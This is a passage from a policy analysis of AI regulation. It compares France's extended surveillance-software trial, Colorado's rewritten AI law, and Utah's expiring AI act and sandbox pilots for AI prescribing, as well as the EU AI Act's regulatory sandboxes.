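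Supporters of an extension had a good argument in 2025. Sénat members who reviewed the trial found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and a report by the Assemblée nationale also called a judgment premature. The evidence supports them, because the committee had followed the software for about nine months, almost entirely with one supplier, and could hardly measure what the software missed. The earlier evaluation therefore influenced the first decision to continue mainly through its weaknesses. A second trial would have been worthwhile if it had tested more suppliers, staged events to count the misses and set in advance the results that would end the experiment.

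This argument does not work for the 2026 extension. The next evaluation was not due until September 2027, so Parliament extended and widened the trial fourteen months before it could have read the results. The software had also been out of use for at least eight months after March 2025, so there was little new experience to learn from. In 2019, the Conseil d'État had criticised authorities for a similar practice, generalising measures before evaluating them.

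The first evaluation may still have influenced the form of the 2026 law. The committee had found that the software worked better when it stayed in one place and users had longer to calibrate it, and that it was more useful where fewer police were present. Longer authorisations at fixed sites fit those findings, but the police would have wanted them without any evaluation, so the match is weak evidence that lawmakers relied on the report. Either way, the results affected how the state uses the technology more than whether it may use it.

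When La Quadrature du Net reviewed the law in September 2026, it was still unclear whether the government would reappoint the evaluation committee. The next report is due three months before the trial ends. The interval was the same in 2024, and it was too short for Parliament to pass a valid extension before the trial lapsed.

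## Colorado's rewritten AI law and Utah's expiring one

France extended its trial before the next evaluation was due. Colorado and Utah also revised their AI laws with little evidence of how they worked, but their legislators did so in public. In both states, anyone can read each version of a bill and listen to the committee hearings. Colorado also requires every bill to get a committee vote and professional lobbyists to report which bills they work on and which side they take. If closed meetings were the main reason the EU gave companies more time, Colorado's open process should have led to a different result.

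### How Colorado replaced a law before it started

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, regulated "high-risk" AI much as the EU's AI Act does. It covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, health care or a place in education. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to EPIC (2026), a privacy campaign group, and called for revisions before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. The duties were to start in February 2026, so on the day he signed the bill, Polis in effect opened a second round of bargaining that lasted more than 20 months. EDRi worried that the AI omnibus would encourage the same kind of renegotiation.

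Legislators failed to amend the law in their 2025 session. Polis called a special session that August, partly to try again. The legislature still could not agree on how to divide liability between developers and the businesses that use their systems, and it passed a bill that only moved the start date to 30 June 2026.

By the spring of 2026, the law also faced pressure from outside the legislature. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in federal court, and an executive order from President Trump targeted state AI laws. On 27 April the court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the state's attorney general confirmed he would not enforce the old law that summer. In the last days of the session, legislators passed a replacement, SB 26-189, which Polis signed on 14 May. Its lead sponsor,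 Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, had also sponsored the 2024 law.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "High-risk" AI systems | Automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people |
| Discrimination | A duty to take steps to prevent it | No such duty |
| Risk programmes and impact assessments | Required | Dropped |
| Main protection for the public | Prevention, with disclosure | Notices, documentation and consumer rights |
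| Start date | 1 February 2026, then 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, and Holland & Knight (2026) adds that it makes special accommodations for hospitals, insurers, lenders and others. The new law is tougher in one respect, because it voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of AI tools.

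The attorney general must also, by 1 January 2027, adopt rules that clarify the disclosure duties, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. The duties start the same day, so businesses may have no time to adjust to the final rules before having to follow them. The date could still be delayed because xAI's case is pending (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

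### What open hearings changed

The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* calls the rewrite "business-backed", and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports broad support from both parties. EPIC objected that the rewrite removed many important safety and testing requirements.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the changes to a report by a bipartisan legislative committee. It says the committee's work grew out of concerns about overregulation that the EU's omnibus deal also reflected. The deal can't have prompted that work, since negotiators reached it only a week before Polis signed the bill, but the Commission's November 2025 proposal might have encouraged the committee.

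Colorado's result was worse than the EU's for the people these systems assess. The EU postponed its high-risk duties for the listed uses by sixteen months but kept nearly all of them, while Colorado postponed its law by a total of eleven months and removed the central duty. Open hearings didn't protect the rule from the groups that wanted a weaker one.

They may still have had some effect, but one state's experience can't show whether they did. Colorado's legislators faced a court order that the EU's negotiators did not, and a state probably has more reason than the EU to fear that companies will move next door. Legislators also worked on compromises with companies and consumer groups in private, outside the hearings, and lobbyists' reports name the client and the bill but not the wording the lobbyist suggested. Colorado's record shows more clearly than the EU's who took part, but it isn't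 much better at showing who got which clause.

The larger difference between Colorado and the EU is how easily voters can hold legislators accountable. Colorado's constitution limits each bill to one subject, and in August 2025 legislators voted on the postponement alone, so voters can look up who supported it. Members of the European Parliament had to vote on the whole omnibus at once.

In Utah, an election followed open pressure on a lawmaker's AI bill. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the state House, proposed a law on the most advanced AI models. It died in the state Senate after the Trump administration sent a letter opposing it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then defeated a sitting senator and won a seat there. Voters may have had other reasons to choose him, but they knew about the bill the letter opposed and could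 judge him on it.

### Utah's law with an end date

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 was a much smaller law than Colorado's. It required members of licensed professions, such as accountants and nurses, to tell people when they were dealing with generative AI, and confirmed that consumer protection law still applies when a business uses generative AI. It also created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The act took effect on 1 May 2024 and was set to expire on 7 May 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*.

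The legislature moved the repeal date to 1 July 2027 in a bill that did nothing else (Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025)). A separate bill in the same session changed the disclosure duty. The office describes that bill as an extension of the 2024 act, but the law firm Davis Polk titled its account *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law*, which fits the text better. Licensed professionals now have to disclose without being asked only in high-risk interactions, such as those involving medical advice, and other businesses have to disclose only when a customer clearly asks.

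The end date forced a vote, as Hamilton thought such dates should, and legislators also revised the act's substance. But they renewed it after only a year, when the office had almost no results to show them. The office had signed its first agreement with a company in December 2024.

### How Utah suspends a rule for one company

The office's main tool is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme that gives selected firms relief from ordinary rules while they test products. A company identifies a state rule that blocks its product. The office then negotiates an agreement with the company and the agency that enforces the rule, and all three must sign. The agreement can set the rule aside, lower the fines or give the company time to fix a violation before any penalty. In return, it limits what the company may do and requires safeguards, reports and disclosures to consumers. The office can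 end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

Utah Legislature (2026) changed these terms in House Bill 320, in force since May. A company can now get two twelve-month extensions instead of one, so a test can last three years. The bill requires the office to audit companies regularly, which the 2024 act did not. It also makes limits on user numbers and location optional, and deletes a clause on setting benchmarks and assessing the outcomes of participation. The office must still report its findings and the outcomes to a legislative committee every year before 30 November, and agreements can contain their own benchmarks.

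The public can read the signed agreements, including the lists of permitted drugs, but outsiders have less chance to influence them beforehand, as the first prescription pilot showed. In that pilot, Doctronic's AI has renewed existing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes since January 2026 (Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). The office says that several medical professionals reviewed the plan before the launch, but its director explained it to the state's medical licensing board in March, after the pilot had begun.

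On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), arguing that the pilot was safe because a physician still approved every renewal. In a footnote, it told the members that such letters may come only out of public meetings. That is a fair point about open government, but the officials making it had launched the pilot before discussing it with the board.

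The board gained some influence afterwards. It now has an AI working group that comments on proposals, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office also tightened Doctronic's agreement. The pilot could originally move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 in each group of drugs. The office also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list. It doesn't attribute these changes to the board, but they address the same worry about too little supervision.

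### The acne pilot

In October 2026 the state let an AI system go further and start a treatment. Nolla Health, a New York company, may diagnose mild to moderate acne in adults and prescribe creams and gels from a short list. Its software has to turn away or refer anyone who is pregnant, has severe acne or falls outside the other limits. A patient fills in a questionnaire, scans their face from five angles and gets a plan in 10 to 15 minutes, for $4.99 a month. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the stages:

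| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a human | None given |

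To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Unlike France with its surveillance trial, Utah decided in advance which results would stop the pilot from advancing.

The pilot can show whether the software stays within its limits, how often physicians overrule it and whether people want the service. It can also reveal gross failures while a physician can still catch them. Its sample is too small to show much more. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 89%. The office itself describes this kind of pilot as requiring agreement across hundreds of cases, which the first 100 patients can't provide.

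The safety target is even weaker. If none of 500 patients had a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Serious harm from acne creams is almost certainly much rarer, so the pilot would probably meet the target even if the AI prescribed rather badly.

Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of quality. If reviewers see the AI's recommendation before forming a view, some will go along with it and inflate the agreement rate. The pilot would give stronger evidence if they examined the photographs first. The pilot also has no target for improvement in patients' skin and no comparison group of similar patients who saw a dermatologist or bought a cream without a prescription. Nolla has registered a separate study of its diagnostic system, but that study uses stored images and partly simulated patients (Nolla Health).

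The third stage matters most for lawmakers, because by then most prescriptions reach patients without a physician reviewing them. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong. A 10% sample has about a one-in-three chance of missing all ten. The reviews of side effects would catch some of these errors but would miss a patient who gets the wrong cream, sees no benefit and gives up.

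Nolla chose acne because it is "well understood, low risk", which makes it a sensible place to start but a poor guide to riskier conditions. What the state learns about supervising such a system may apply to those conditions better than the safety results will.

Patients who are harmed keep their right to sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from disclaiming liability in its terms of use, and companies in the programme must have insurance for AI-related risks or cover the costs themselves.

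### Whether Utah will learn in time

The office's annual report arrives before the legislature meets in January, and the act expires in July. This gives legislators more time to use the report than the EU's message-scanning law does, where the evaluation is due about nine weeks before the end date. But the acne pilot began in October and its first two stages take at least twelve weeks, so the third can't start before about the turn of the year. The 2026 report could cover the first stage at best. Legislators will have to decide whether to renew the act with only a few weeks of evidence from the third stage, which is the one they most need to understand.

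The agreement also runs for twelve months from launch, about three months past the act's repeal date. If the act lapsed, the office would lose its power to grant relief, and the pilot would probably have to stop early. Nolla therefore has a strong interest in the act's renewal, and its patients have a smaller one.

On 24 November the office posted its next proposed rule, on clinical AI, for the 2027 session and asked for comments. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), any system that acts before a clinician has reviewed the specific case could operate only under a sandbox agreement. Checking a sample, or checking after the patient has the result, would not count as meaningful review. By that definition, the acne system would have no meaningful review after its first stage.

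The draft is cautious and would make whoever controls such a system liable for malpractice as a health care provider. It would also turn the sandbox from a temporary test into the only way to offer autonomous care in Utah. The office would still decide case by case which companies get in, and an agreement can last at most three years. The draft leaves open what a company would do after that.

### Do sandboxes inform rules or help firms?

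Utah's mental health chatbot law is the best evidence that the office turns study into rules. The office made these chatbots its first topic in July 2024, according to Axios' *Utah leads multistate push to regulate AI in health care* (2024), and the legislature passed the law in its next session. However, the research and consultation probably mattered more than the sandbox. ElizaChat, which makes a wellness app for teenagers, signed its sandbox agreement on 2 December 2024 (Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*), only weeks before that session began, so the legislature can't have learned much from how the app performed.

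The evidence for what firms gain is firmer. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) studied financial technology firms in the UK financial regulator's sandbox. Firms that entered raised 15% more capital afterwards than firms that had not, and their chance of raising any capital rose by half. Some of this may reflect the regulator's skill at picking promising firms, although the study compared groups that entered at different times to limit that problem. It also found signs that admission reassured investors who could not easily judge a young firm themselves.

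Utah tries to prevent this effect by forbidding companies to imply that the state endorses them, but it allows factual statements. Nolla could truthfully announce that it was the first company in the country with a state regulator's permission for AI to issue initial prescriptions, and an investor or patient may take that as an endorsement.

Sandboxes can still be useful for lawmaking, but they often fall short of the standards that Ranchordás sets for legal experiments. Firms apply and officials choose the strongest, so the results describe the best-prepared companies under the closest supervision. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, thinks a lack of proof that these tools work is a bigger obstacle than policy (Hughes (2026), in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). Sandboxes could supply some of that proof if their designers planned for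 it from the start.

### The EU's own sandboxes

The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or with others. The omnibus extended the deadline by a year, to 2 August 2027. Utah suspends a rule for a company, but in these sandboxes the company's duties stay in place, and the authority supervises it and explains how to meet them. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the Act for what happens in the sandbox, but it remains liable to anyone it harms.

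At the end, the authority writes a report that the company can use to help show that it complies. The Commission and the AI Board may read the report only if the company agrees, and it can be published only if both the company and the authority consent. The public is therefore least likely to read about failed tests, although these could teach lawmakers the most. Utah publishes its agreements without asking for consent, and its legislators get a report every year.

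National authorities must also publish yearly reports on their sandboxes, or summaries of those reports, starting a year after a sandbox opens. If a country opens one at the deadline, its first report will come in August 2028. By then the high-risk duties for hiring tools and the other listed uses will have applied for eight months. The Commission's report on whether to change the list of high-risk areas is also due that month. The sandboxes could realistically inform the review of the whole Act, due in August 2029.
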